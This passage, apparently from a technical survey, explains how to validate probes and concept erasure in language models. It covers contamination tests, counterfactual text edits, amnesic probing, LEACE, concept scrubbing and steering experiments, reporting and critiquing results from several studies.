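Braun then ran the test on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. When Braun compared training texts with held-out texts, baseline accuracies were 0.490 to 0.521 and no result was significant, as expected for texts that the models saw about once. On WikiMIA, where the two sets of Wikipedia texts come from different periods, the baseline reached about 0.86 without using the model, so Braun treated this comparison as unusable.

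The more demanding test used a model whose developers had deliberately added randomly selected questions from the PIQA benchmark to its training data. Because the selection was random, the added and withheld questions were comparable, and the baseline could hardly distinguish them (0.508 to 0.515). Braun tested questions that the model had seen 7 or 50 times, giving the model either the full text or only the opening question.

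| Copies in training | Text | Original p | Spread of correction ÷ spread of null | Revised p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

The only significant result was for 7 copies, although 50 copies should leave a stronger trace. This happened because the permutation test treated the placebo correction as a known constant, even though it depends on a random split of the reference items. Braun re-estimated the correction with eight splits and found that its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution.

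If the null is roughly normal, the significant result's p = 0.0075 puts it 2.43 standard deviations above the null's centre. Adding an independent error with a standard deviation 1.31 times the null's multiplies the total standard deviation by √(1 + 1.31²), or 1.65. The result is then 1.48 standard deviations above the centre, which gives p ≈ 0.07, close to Braun's 0.0745. This revised p-value is approximate, because a standard deviation estimated from eight values is typically off by about a quarter, and because the two sources of error involve some of the same items and so may not be independent.

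The original simulations had not revealed the problem because their placebo groups were split on almost the same variable that caused the surface difference. With real text, a researcher has only a rough substitute for that variable. When Braun split the simulated groups on a similarly rough substitute, the correction's standard deviation rose about twentyfold.

Braun wrote both the test and the simulators, so the error rates need independent confirmation. But the reasons for the failures don't depend on contamination. In any comparison with a separately trained baseline, a poor baseline can inflate the result, and any estimated correction adds uncertainty.

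### Validating a residual probe

The same sequence can be adapted to a probe trained on residualized or erased hidden states:

1. **Simulate a null.** Keep the real hidden states and draw artificial target labels that depend only on the nuisance, at the rates found in the real data. Run the complete residual test on many such sets of labels. At the 5% level, it should report a surviving signal in about 5% of them.
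2. **Plant an effect.** Add a small vector to the hidden states of examples with a positive artificial label. Increase its length until the test detects it in, say, 80% of runs, and report that length with any negative result.
3. **Measure the correction.** Re-estimate the control or the erased direction on different samples of real data. If the residual score varies by about as much as the null distribution does, include that variation in the p-value.
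4. **Test real data with no expected effect.** Braun recommends splitting the reference items at random and running the whole test on the two halves. Over 20 such splits, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The simulated null is informative only if its control is as imperfect as the real one. If the nuisance is problem difficulty, for example, a researcher could draw the artificial labels from solve rates over 20 attempts, then run the residual test controlling only for solve rates over five other attempts. If the test still finds a signal in far more than 5% of runs, the control is too noisy to support a positive result on the real labels.

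## Checking probes and erasure against edited inputs

Regression and projection adjust for a nuisance after the model has read the text, so they can remove only what the control captures. A researcher can instead edit the text so that only the nuisance changes, then compare the same trained probe's scores on the original and edited versions. Anything the edit leaves unchanged can't contribute to the difference in scores, even if nobody measured it.

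Social scientists look for two kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), measurements of the same thing should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than measurements of different things (discriminant validity). A probe has convergent evidence if its score rises when someone edits the target. For discriminant evidence, Klein requires more than a low correlation with the nuisance. Among reviews with the same service, a service score should not depend on the food. Across all reviews, even a perfect service score will correlate with food, because good service and good food often go together.

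### Separating the nuisance from the editing

Rewriting a text can change it in unintended ways, and a probe may respond to those changes. Klein therefore compares nuisance edits with placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and change neither the target nor the nuisance. If placebo edits change the probe's score as much as nuisance edits do, the effect of the nuisance edits is not evidence that the probe is sensitive to the nuisance. Devbunova's formal rewrites of chat messages served as a similar control, showing that rewriting alone barely changed the probe's output.

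A placebo edit controls for side effects only if it has the same ones as the real edit. For example, language models often correct typos when they rewrite a sentence, and a synonym swap would not reproduce those corrections. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this in *RATE* by rewriting twice. They study reward models, which score the responses of language models, but the method would work for any score. Suppose a text has N = 1 and some typos. Changing N to 0 lowers its score by a, and correcting the typos raises it by q.

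| Version | N | Typos | Change in score from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | Present | 0 |
| Rewrite | 0 | Corrected | q − a |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | 1 | Corrected | q |

Comparing the original with the rewrite gives an effect of a − q, while comparing the two rewrites gives a. Reber and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct average effect if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score without interacting with the attribute under study. The method would be biased if, for instance, adding a negation made sentences more awkward than removing one.

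### Klein's test of equally accurate probes

Klein tested a large number of probes on inputs with nuisance edits in four settings. The restaurant reviews come from the data set in *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 real reviews to change one aspect of the meal at a time, producing 15,089 texts in all, and five workers labelled each text. For the other settings, a language model, gpt-oss-120b, proposed the edits. In biographies, it swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. In Amazon product reviews, it added or removed negation ("doesn't work" became "fails") or references to the writer ("Would recommend" became "I would recommend"). Klein then kept only the edits that two language models both accepted.

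| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edits judged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 210 | 41% |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation | 1,427 | 58% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | First person | 1,083 | 68% |

The probes use hidden states from seven layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over tokens. At each layer, Klein fitted one difference in means, five logistic probes with different penalties and four probes by partial least squares, which finds directions that covary with the target. This gives 70 standard probes per setting. Klein also trained 35 logistic probes after within-class erasure of the nuisance. Klein fitted each probe on three samples of 2,000 texts, and repeated this with the target and nuisance agreeing in 50%, 70% or 90% of training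 examples.

The main measures are as follows:

- **AUROC** for the target, on test data with the same agreement as the training data.
- **Leakage**, the distance from 0.5 of the score's AUROC for the nuisance among examples with the same target value, averaged over the two values.
- **Conflict AUROC**, the AUROC for the target using only examples where the target and nuisance disagree.
- **Nuisance shift**, the average change in score when an edit flips only the nuisance, divided by the average gap between the target classes on data where the two are uncorrelated. A positive shift is towards the class that the new nuisance value accompanied in training.

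Four noiseless scores show how these measures differ. The last is the kind of score that marginal erasure leaves behind.

| Score | AUROC | Leakage | Conflict AUROC | Nuisance shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T + 0.01N | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| T + 0.5N | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| T − 0.8N | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 |

Only the nuisance shift distinguishes all four. Leakage detects that a score depends on the nuisance, but when there is no noise, it reaches its maximum no matter how slight the dependence is.

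### Similar accuracy, different sensitivity

Klein called a probe equivalent to the most accurate one if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their AUROCs was within ±0.01. The table shows the number of equivalent standard probes and the range of their nuisance shifts when the training labels agreed in 90% of examples.

| Nuisance edited | Qwen: probes | Qwen: shift | Gemma: probes | Gemma: shift |
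|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sentiment | 9 | 0.54–0.83 | 8 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Gender | 65 | 0.09–0.42 | 61 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negation | 45 | 0.03–0.12 | 60 | 0.02–0.11 |
| First person | 27 | 0.11–0.22 | 49 | 0.06–0.25 |

For the nine Qwen service probes, changing only the opinion of the food moved the score at least halfway to the other service class. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between classes, but these edits were smaller than the crowdworkers' rewrites, so they are a weaker comparison for restaurant reviews.

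Neither a probe's AUROC nor its response to service edits would have revealed the problem. Every service probe with an AUROC within 0.01 of the best responded strongly to edits of the service opinion, by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, but responses to food edits ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across the training conditions. Probes with higher AUROC weren't reliably less sensitive to food edits either. Among the more accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the setting and model.

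The conflict AUROC, measured on reviews where the opinions of food and service disagreed, was more informative. The best Qwen service probe had an ordinary AUROC of 0.966, but probes within 0.01 of that had conflict AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.69, so some did no better than chance on these reviews. Their ordinary AUROC stayed high because such reviews made up only a tenth of the test distribution.

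Accuracy on edited texts can also miss a dependence that the probe's score would reveal. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests whether grammaticality probes are really tracking how probable a sentence is. When the researchers manipulated the sentences so that probability counted against the correct answer, accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points for any model. It also fell by up to 2.61 points when probability favoured the correct answer, so the manipulation may explain much of the drop. This is good evidence that the probes do not simply detect probability. But a score like T + 0.5N would also keep its accuracy under such a test, so a moderate dependence remains possible.

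### Where the sensitivity comes from

The two Amazon settings show that a correlation in the probe's training sample is enough to make the probe depend on a nuisance, even one that isn't naturally related to the target. In ordinary reviews, negation appears in 64% of negative and 30% of positive texts, while the first person appears in 66% and 68%. Yet when Klein selected training data with 90% agreement between nuisance and target, the median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

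With crossed training data (50% agreement), most of the systematic effect disappeared. The most accurate probes had average shifts within ±0.08 for gender, negation and the first person. The service probes were less consistent, with shifts of 0.02 to 0.28 in Qwen. Food edits still moved individual scores in both directions, and these changes partly cancelled in the average. The median Qwen service probe had an average shift of 0.07 but an average absolute change of 0.25.

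Balancing the training data doesn't make the probe's direction orthogonal to the nuisance. Let u be the difference in average hidden state between good and bad service, and v the change that a food edit produces. A difference-in-means probe has weights u, so its nuisance shift is

(u·v) / (u·u) = κ|v| / |u|

where κ is the cosine similarity between u and v. If u and v are equally long, the shift is simply κ, even in perfectly balanced data. Klein measured cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83 between the service direction and the within-class food direction. This geometry predicted the food sensitivity of the difference-in-means probes with an average error of 0.11.

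A logistic probe can partly cancel this overlap, as it does other noise. With balanced data, the logistic probes that Klein selected for accuracy had food shifts of 0.13 in Qwen and about zero in Gemma.

### Erasure and selection without edits

Within-class erasure lowered sensitivity but did not always remove it. In Qwen, the shift fell from 0.22 to 0.07 for gender, from 0.17 to 0.07 for the first person, and from 0.83 to 0.34 for food. In Gemma, the food shift fell from 0.63 to 0.14. For these comparisons, Klein used the probe layer and penalty with the highest AUROC on development data, which were separate from the test data.

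Imprecise estimation probably explains part of the remaining shift. With 90% agreement and balanced classes, a sample of 2,000 texts contains only about 200 in which the target and nuisance disagree, or about 100 for each combination. An edit may also change the hidden state in ways that the average difference between unedited texts does not capture.

Edits take a lot of work to make, so Klein tested whether researchers could choose a less sensitive probe using only nuisance labels. The table shows the shift on edited test texts for probes selected on development data. Each cell lists Qwen first, then Gemma.

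| Nuisance | Highest AUROC | Highest conflict AUROC | Highest conflict AUROC, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sentiment | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| First person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

Choosing the probe by conflict AUROC reduced the shift wherever the default probe was sensitive. It lowered ordinary AUROC by at most 0.012 on average, or 0.007 with the erased probes included. Minimizing leakage was less reliable and raised the shift for negation, from 0.04 to 0.07 in Qwen.

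Conflict AUROC still does not measure validity. As Klein points out, the score −N ranks the target perfectly when T and N always disagree. For the same reason, conflict AUROC would be a poor way to choose between within-class and marginal erasure. In the earlier example with 90% agreement and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the clean score for T has a conflict AUROC of 0.92. Marginal erasure leaves the score T − 0.8N, which reaches 0.98 because subtracting the nuisance widens the gap between target classes on conflict examples. A researcher who looked only at conflict AUROC would choose T − 0.8N, despite its nuisance shift of −0.8. Its ordinary AUROC is only 0.64, so researchers should check both measures and edit at least some texts.

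### How reliable are the edits?

The conclusions depend on the edits changing only the nuisance. Klein checked the two judges against human labels on 529 edits of restaurant reviews, chosen to include many failures. Together, the judges rejected 84% of the failed edits. Of the edits they accepted, 94% were correct according to the labels. Even if each of the other 6% had moved the service score by a full class gap, they would have added only 0.06 to the average shift, far too little to explain shifts of 0.54 or more.

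But the judges also rejected half of the correct edits, so the accepted ones may be unrepresentative. Among the most accurate Qwen service probes, shifts ranged from 0.61 to 1.15 on all 210 food edits and from 0.46 to 0.89 on the accepted ones. The ranking of the probes changed little, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the exact size of any shift.

Klein also planted errors in edits that the judges had previously accepted. Together, the two judges accepted at most 8% of reversed opinions and none of the changed occupations, but 18% of biographies with mixed gender cues. On its own, gpt-oss-120b, the model that wrote the edits, accepted 58% to 68% of edits that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker, so detecting these errors depended mainly on the other judge.

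This result is consistent with *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which compared 15 judge models with 90 human participants at deciding whether an edit had changed a text's correct label. The judges that agreed best with people came from a different model family than the editor and had no additional training on the data set. Even the best judge's estimate of how often edits succeeded differed from the human estimate by about 23 percentage points on average. Models that classified ordinary texts accurately were not necessarily good judges of edits.

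The results for negation are the most vulnerable to bad edits. Two other language models checked a sample of accepted edits and rated 12% to 22% of the negation edits as wrong, often because adding a negation had weakened the opinion ("one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary"). The shifts for negation were only 0.02 to 0.12, so such mistakes could account for much of them. Removing "not" can also strengthen an opinion, as when "not good" becomes "bad". Klein suspects this explains why negation edits still moved scores slightly after balanced training.

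Some nuisances are nearly impossible to edit alone. Klein tried replacing mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people in online comments with other groups while keeping toxicity the same. The judges jointly accepted only 13% of the main swaps, because changing the group often changes the claim. A comment that a baker discriminated against a gay couple is a different accusation if the couple is straight. An edit test also covers only the nuisance it edits, so a small shift for gender doesn't show that the shift for age would also be small.

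### Comparing erasure with counterfactual texts

Researchers also use erasure to estimate how much a concept affects a model's output. They erase the concept from the hidden states and attribute the resulting change in output to that concept. They can check this estimate by running the model on the original and edited versions of a text and measuring the change in output directly.

Abraham and colleagues created the CEBaB benchmark for this purpose. They fine-tuned models to predict a review's star rating, measured how each edit changed the prediction, and compared these changes with estimates from several explanation methods. For BERT, the best method overall was a simple baseline that found another review with the desired combination of opinions and subtracted the two predictions. INLP tied with it on the direction of the effects but not on their size.

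INLP can estimate only the effect of removing any mention of an aspect from a review, so it can't estimate the effect of changing praise to criticism. The effect of removal also depends on whether the original opinion was positive or negative. Removing a negative opinion of the food raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.00 star, while removing a positive one lowered it by 0.82.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that human edits reflect the editor's idea of what should change, not the process that produced the original text. They therefore built a benchmark in which they control that process:

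1. They specify a causal model, a set of equations that determines each concept from its causes and random noise.
2. GPT-4o writes a text from the concept values, a persona and a template. It uses deterministic settings, so that the same inputs should always produce the same text.
3. To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, keep the noise, persona and template the same, recalculate every concept that the change affects, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

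Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models, using three data sets. The models predict exposure to workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from medical forum posts, and the quality of job applicants from their personal statements. Error distance measures how far an estimated effect is from the measured one. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes.

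The LEACE results cover only the medical posts and three fine-tuned models. The published overall averages for some other methods include two more models, so the table averages only the results for those three.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Best matching method | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Worst matching method | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.59 | 0.47 |
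| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The matching methods, like the CEBaB baseline, find similar texts in which the concept has the desired value. All five did better than LEACE, whose order-faithfulness was close to the 0.5 expected from random ordering. LEACE did somewhat better at ranking the overall importance of seven symptoms, putting an average of 13 of the 21 pairs in the right order, compared with 9 for the written counterfactuals and 18 for the best matching method.

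The check is restricted to medical posts because a symptom can be absent. Toker and colleagues therefore treat erasing a symptom as equivalent to removing it from the text. Changing an applicant's gender from female to male replaces one value with another, and erasing gender corresponds to neither value.

Even for symptoms, however, erasure changes hidden states differently from removing the symptom from the text. LEACE moves the average hidden states of texts with and without the symptom to the overall average. If p is the share of texts that mention the symptom and δ is the average hidden state of those texts minus that of the others, erasure moves texts with the symptom by −(1 − p)δ on average, whereas removing the symptom would move them by −δ. When half of the texts mention the symptom, erasure therefore produces only half of that change. It also moves texts without the symptom by pδ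 on average, towards those that have it. Subtracting a further pδ from every erased state would bring the average to that of texts without the symptom.

The implementation may also have put LEACE at a disadvantage. Toker and colleagues describe fitting the eraser on final-layer hidden states but applying it at the embedding layer, where the model first converts tokens into vectors. If the code does this, LEACE's guarantee does not apply, because the means and covariances differ between layers. The low score would then be poor evidence of how well LEACE works when it is fitted and applied at the same layer.

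LIBERTy's counterfactuals also differ from nuisance-only edits because they can change other concepts that the edited concept affects. In one pair of interviews, changing the nurse's gender also changed the department from psychiatry to intensive care, because gender affects department in the causal model. The benchmark correctly counts this as part of gender's total effect on the prediction. But a department probe that responded to this pair would be correct, since the department did change. To test the probe's sensitivity to gender with LIBERTy, a researcher would have to generate new texts that change gender but keep the department the same.

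## From decodability to claims about what the model uses

Editing a text shows what a probe's score responds to, but the probe is not part of the model. To find out whether the model uses a property, a researcher has to change the hidden state, let the model finish its computation and examine the output.

### Erasing a property during the computation

The standard test combines erasure with a control:

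1. Train a probe to confirm that the property is decodable at the chosen layer.
2. Erase the property from the hidden states at that layer, and confirm on new examples that a newly trained probe can no longer predict it.
3. Pass the edited states through the rest of the model and measure the change in its output.
4. Repeat step 3 after removing random directions instead. The random removal should delete as many dimensions as the erasure did and move the hidden states about as far.

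If erasure changes the output much more than random removal does, the researcher infers that the model uses the property.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to BERT, which predicts each word from the final hidden state at its position. In their main experiment, BERT could see the words it had to predict, so it got 94% of them right. They erased six properties one at a time with INLP and passed the edited states to BERT's word-prediction layer. One was the dependency label, which gives a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object.

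| Property erased | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
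| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that is decodable but apparently unused. Probes predicted them far more accurately than always guessing the most common class would, yet erasing them did not harm word prediction. This result covers only the word-prediction layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

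They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction (a rank correlation of 0.085). With only six properties, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant, so this result is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property.

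### What a random control has to match

BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 random directions leaves only 30. Almost nothing survives either kind of removal, so we can learn little about dependency labels from the gap between 7.1% and 12.3%. The problem was worse when Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict. INLP then produced 820 directions for dependency labels, more than the hidden state has dimensions. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.67% after either erasure or random removal, because neither left anything in the hidden state.

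Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with visible words for three of the properties. They compared INLP with two erasers that remove at most one direction per class. Each cell below gives word accuracy after erasure, then after random removal. Accuracy before any removal was 94.12%.

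| Eraser | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74% / 4.67% | 14.60% / 4.86% | 72.95% / 90.21% |
| Mean Projection | 79.49% / 93.98% | 65.39% / 93.85% | 86.87% / 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% / 93.71% | 70.96% / 94.01% | 90.18% / 93.95% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link there. The control seems to be at fault, because it matched the number of directions INLP removed but not their rank, the number of dimensions actually removed. For dependency labels they removed 779 random directions, enough to span all 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 4.67%, exactly what Elazar and colleagues got when nothing remained of the hidden state. Removing INLP's own 779 directions left accuracy a little higher, presumably because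 some of them were combinations of others.

The results are much clearer with the other two erasers, Mean Projection and LEACE. Erasing any of the three properties lowered accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points, while randomly removing the same number of directions lowered it by less than half a point. The size of the drop still depends on the eraser. For dependency labels, it was 85 points with INLP, 15 with Mean Projection and 7 with LEACE. Mean Projection and LEACE should remove the same differences between class means, but they can affect a fixed readout, such as BERT's word-prediction layer, differently. LEACE changes the hidden states the least, so its estimate is the most conservative.

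Erasing the same number of random directions does not necessarily move the hidden states as far. On average, 41 random directions contain only about 5% of the variance of a 768-dimensional state. Directions that separate grammatical classes probably contain more, so erasing them may do more damage simply because it changes the state more. A stricter control would erase an unrelated property whose removal moves the hidden states about as far.

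Both studies also tried to restore the lost information. They attached each word's correct label to its edited hidden state and retrained the output layer. If erasure removed only that label, accuracy should recover. In the original study, accuracy reached 73.8% after INLP erased dependency labels, which suggests that INLP had also removed much other information. In the later study, after Mean Projection or LEACE, accuracy recovered to between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three properties. This is above the original 94.1% because the labels add information. Retraining can restore some accuracy by itself, though, so researchers should also retrain with shuffled labels and compare how much accuracy recovers in each case.

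### Erasing a property at every layer

Erasing a property at one layer doesn't prevent later layers from computing it again, for example from the words at other positions. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. The damage to word prediction was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. They interpret this as a sign that the effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, but the same pattern would appear if BERT used part of speech in earlier layers and could recompute it after it was erased there.

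Their second method, concept scrubbing, erases the property at every layer. Each edit changes the hidden states in later layers, so an eraser fitted to the unedited model may fail there. They therefore fitted the erasers in sequence, applying each one before computing the hidden states used to fit the next. The table shows the results for part of speech in several models, measured in the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text (lower is better).

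| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL is an earlier eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates. It did more damage than LEACE in every model. Belrose and colleagues point out that a researcher using only SAL would have overestimated the effect of part of speech.

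The last column suggests that the LEACE figures are overestimates too. It shows how well a predictor does if it knows only how common each token is. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could do at least this well by using those frequencies. Pythia 6.9B and 12B did considerably worse than this after LEACE scrubbing, so some of their loss must come from later layers processing the edited states badly. The random control, which barely changed the models' performance, does not measure that effect.

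### Incomplete and collateral removal

If erasure leaves the output unchanged, the model may not use the property, or the erasure may have been incomplete. A linear eraser can leave a nonlinear trace that later layers can use, and an edit at one position leaves any copies at other positions intact. A null result is informative only if the researcher has ruled out incomplete erasure.

A change in the output is also ambiguous, because the erasure may have removed something else that the model uses. In the earlier example where T and N agree in 90% of cases, suppose the model's output depends only on u·h, the clean readout of T, and not on N. Marginal erasure of N would leave the output proportional to T − 0.8N, apart from noise and a constant. The output's AUROC for T would drop sharply, and the output would now depend on N.

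A researcher who saw this drop would wrongly conclude that the model had relied on N. Removing a random direction would not expose the mistake, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space hardly overlaps with u. This control rules out damage from deleting arbitrary dimensions, but not damage to properties correlated with the erased one. Within-class erasure would leave the output unchanged, which is the correct result for a model that ignores N.

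### Measuring completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring both kinds of failure directly. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the target property, and intervention selectivity is how well it leaves other properties unchanged. Intervention selectivity is different from control-task selectivity.

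They measure both with validation probes, trained on separate data in which the target property and the other property are independent. A validation probe assigns a probability to each value of a property. Let P be these probabilities after the intervention and P* the ideal ones. The total variation distance δ between them is half the sum of the absolute differences. For an intervention that replaces one value with another, P* puts all the probability on the new value, and

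completeness = 1 − δ(P, P*)

For an intervention that removes a property with k possible values, P* is uniform, and

completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)]·δ(P, P*)

Selectivity is based on the distance between a validation probe's probabilities for the other property before and after the intervention. This distance is divided by its largest possible value, and the result is subtracted from 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

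Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", which determines whether the verb should be singular or plural. The other property was the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys". The table gives each method's most reliable setting at the final layer.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
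|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves each hidden state across their decision boundaries instead of projecting the difference away. The nonlinear methods adjust the hidden state until a small neural network predicts the new value. No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

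The low scores for removal do not necessarily mean that the erasures failed, because the formula measures only how confident the validation probe is. Suppose that after an erasure the probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 for half of the singular subjects and half of the plural ones, and 0.1 for the rest. Its predictions contain no information about number, but each is 0.4 away from the uniform distribution, so completeness is only 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Canby and colleagues also warn that the probes' predictions may be unreliable because the probes were not trained on erased states.

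Still, a probe trained on unedited states resembles the model's later layers in one important way, because neither adapts to the edit. The selectivity scores are also limited, because they cover only the properties that someone chose to test. Here that was a single property, so a high score would not rule out damage to others.

### Why a probe at chance does not show necessity

Some researchers erase a property and then report only that a probe's accuracy fell to chance. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied whether the correctness of an answer to a factual question can be decoded from a model's hidden states. Across 11 models, probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. In five of the models, they then erased the correctness direction with RLACE, and the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51.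 They write that erasure "shows necessity" and conclude that the direction is causal and necessary.

The fall in probe accuracy shows that the erasure worked. Complete linear erasure reduces a linear probe to chance whether or not the model uses the property. For example, if the model's output depends only on a·h and correctness lies along a direction u orthogonal to a, erasing u will reduce the probe to chance and leave every output unchanged. Cho and colleagues correctly describe the subspace more narrowly in one place as "necessary for detection", but it is their probe that does the detecting. To show that the model needs the direction, they would have to report the model's answers after the erasure.

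They did measure answers when they added the direction instead of removing it. On 617 held-out questions, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's error rate was 0.56 without steering, 0.52 after steering towards correctness and 0.61 after steering away from it. The two steered error rates differed by 9.1 percentage points, compared with less than one point for random and orthogonal directions. The steering experiment on reasoning types showed why such controls are essential. Across six models, including this one, the difference ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. If the two steered runs were independent samples, the standard error of such a difference would be about 2.8 points. Using the same questions for both runs should make the comparison more precise, but the smallest effects remain uncertain.

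A third method, distributed alignment search, looks for a small subspace where swapping the contents between a correct and an incorrect example flips the prediction. In five models, performance peaked with subspaces of 1 to 5 dimensions, and Cho and colleagues take this as an upper limit on how many dimensions carry the causal effect. However, a 32-dimensional subspace can contain any of the smaller ones, so it must perform worse because it is harder to fit. The peak therefore shows where the search worked best and doesn't establish that the model uses at most five dimensions. Cho and colleagues also report the outcome as an AUROC for predicted correctness, which is less direct evidence about behaviour than the error rates from steering.

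### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering tests sufficiency, whether adding a direction is enough to change the output. Removal tests necessity, whether the output changes when the direction is absent. In a model whose output is a·h, adding α times a unit vector w changes the output by

α(a·w)

while projecting out w changes it by

−(w·h)(a·w)

The effects of steering and removal both depend on a·w, the overlap between w and the direction that the model uses. Steering multiplies this overlap by α, which the researcher chooses, while removal multiplies it by w·h, which the model produces on ordinary text. Suppose the overlap is 0.1 and w·h typically varies by 1. Steering with α = 50 changes the output by 5, but removal typically changes it by 0.1. In this case, steering along w is an effective way to control the model, even though w plays almost no part in its normal computation.

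In a nonlinear model, the two tests can disagree in other ways. If either of two directions can trigger an output, adding one produces the output, but removing one does nothing because the other remains. If the output requires both, removing either stops it, while adding only one has no effect.

A direction therefore has to pass three separate tests. It may detect the property, steer the behaviour when added, and silence the behaviour when projected out. A confound can produce a direction that passes only two. Let

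h = Tu + 5Nv

with T and N agreeing in 90% of cases, and let the model's output again be u·h. The difference between the average states for T = 1 and T = 0 is u + 4v, which is mostly the confound. It detects T well on these data, and adding it raises the output. After the researcher projects it out, no linear probe can predict T better than a constant guess. But the model's output becomes 0.94T − 1.18N. Among inputs with the same N, it still responds to T with 94% of its original strength.

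Researchers can also use projection to find out what a steering vector contains. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models while they played two gambling-like games and answered questionnaires about risk. One was a card game in which turning over more cards is riskier. Some of the steering vectors came from instructions to do things like flip as many cards as possible. Such a vector might encode risk-taking or just a preference for large quantities.

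They estimated directions for these surface features and projected them out of the steering vectors before steering the model. The vectors kept only 32% of their effect on the games (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), so most of the effect depended on surface features. However, a preference for more cards is arguably part of taking risks in this game. If so, projecting it out is over-control, like removing negation when studying sentiment.

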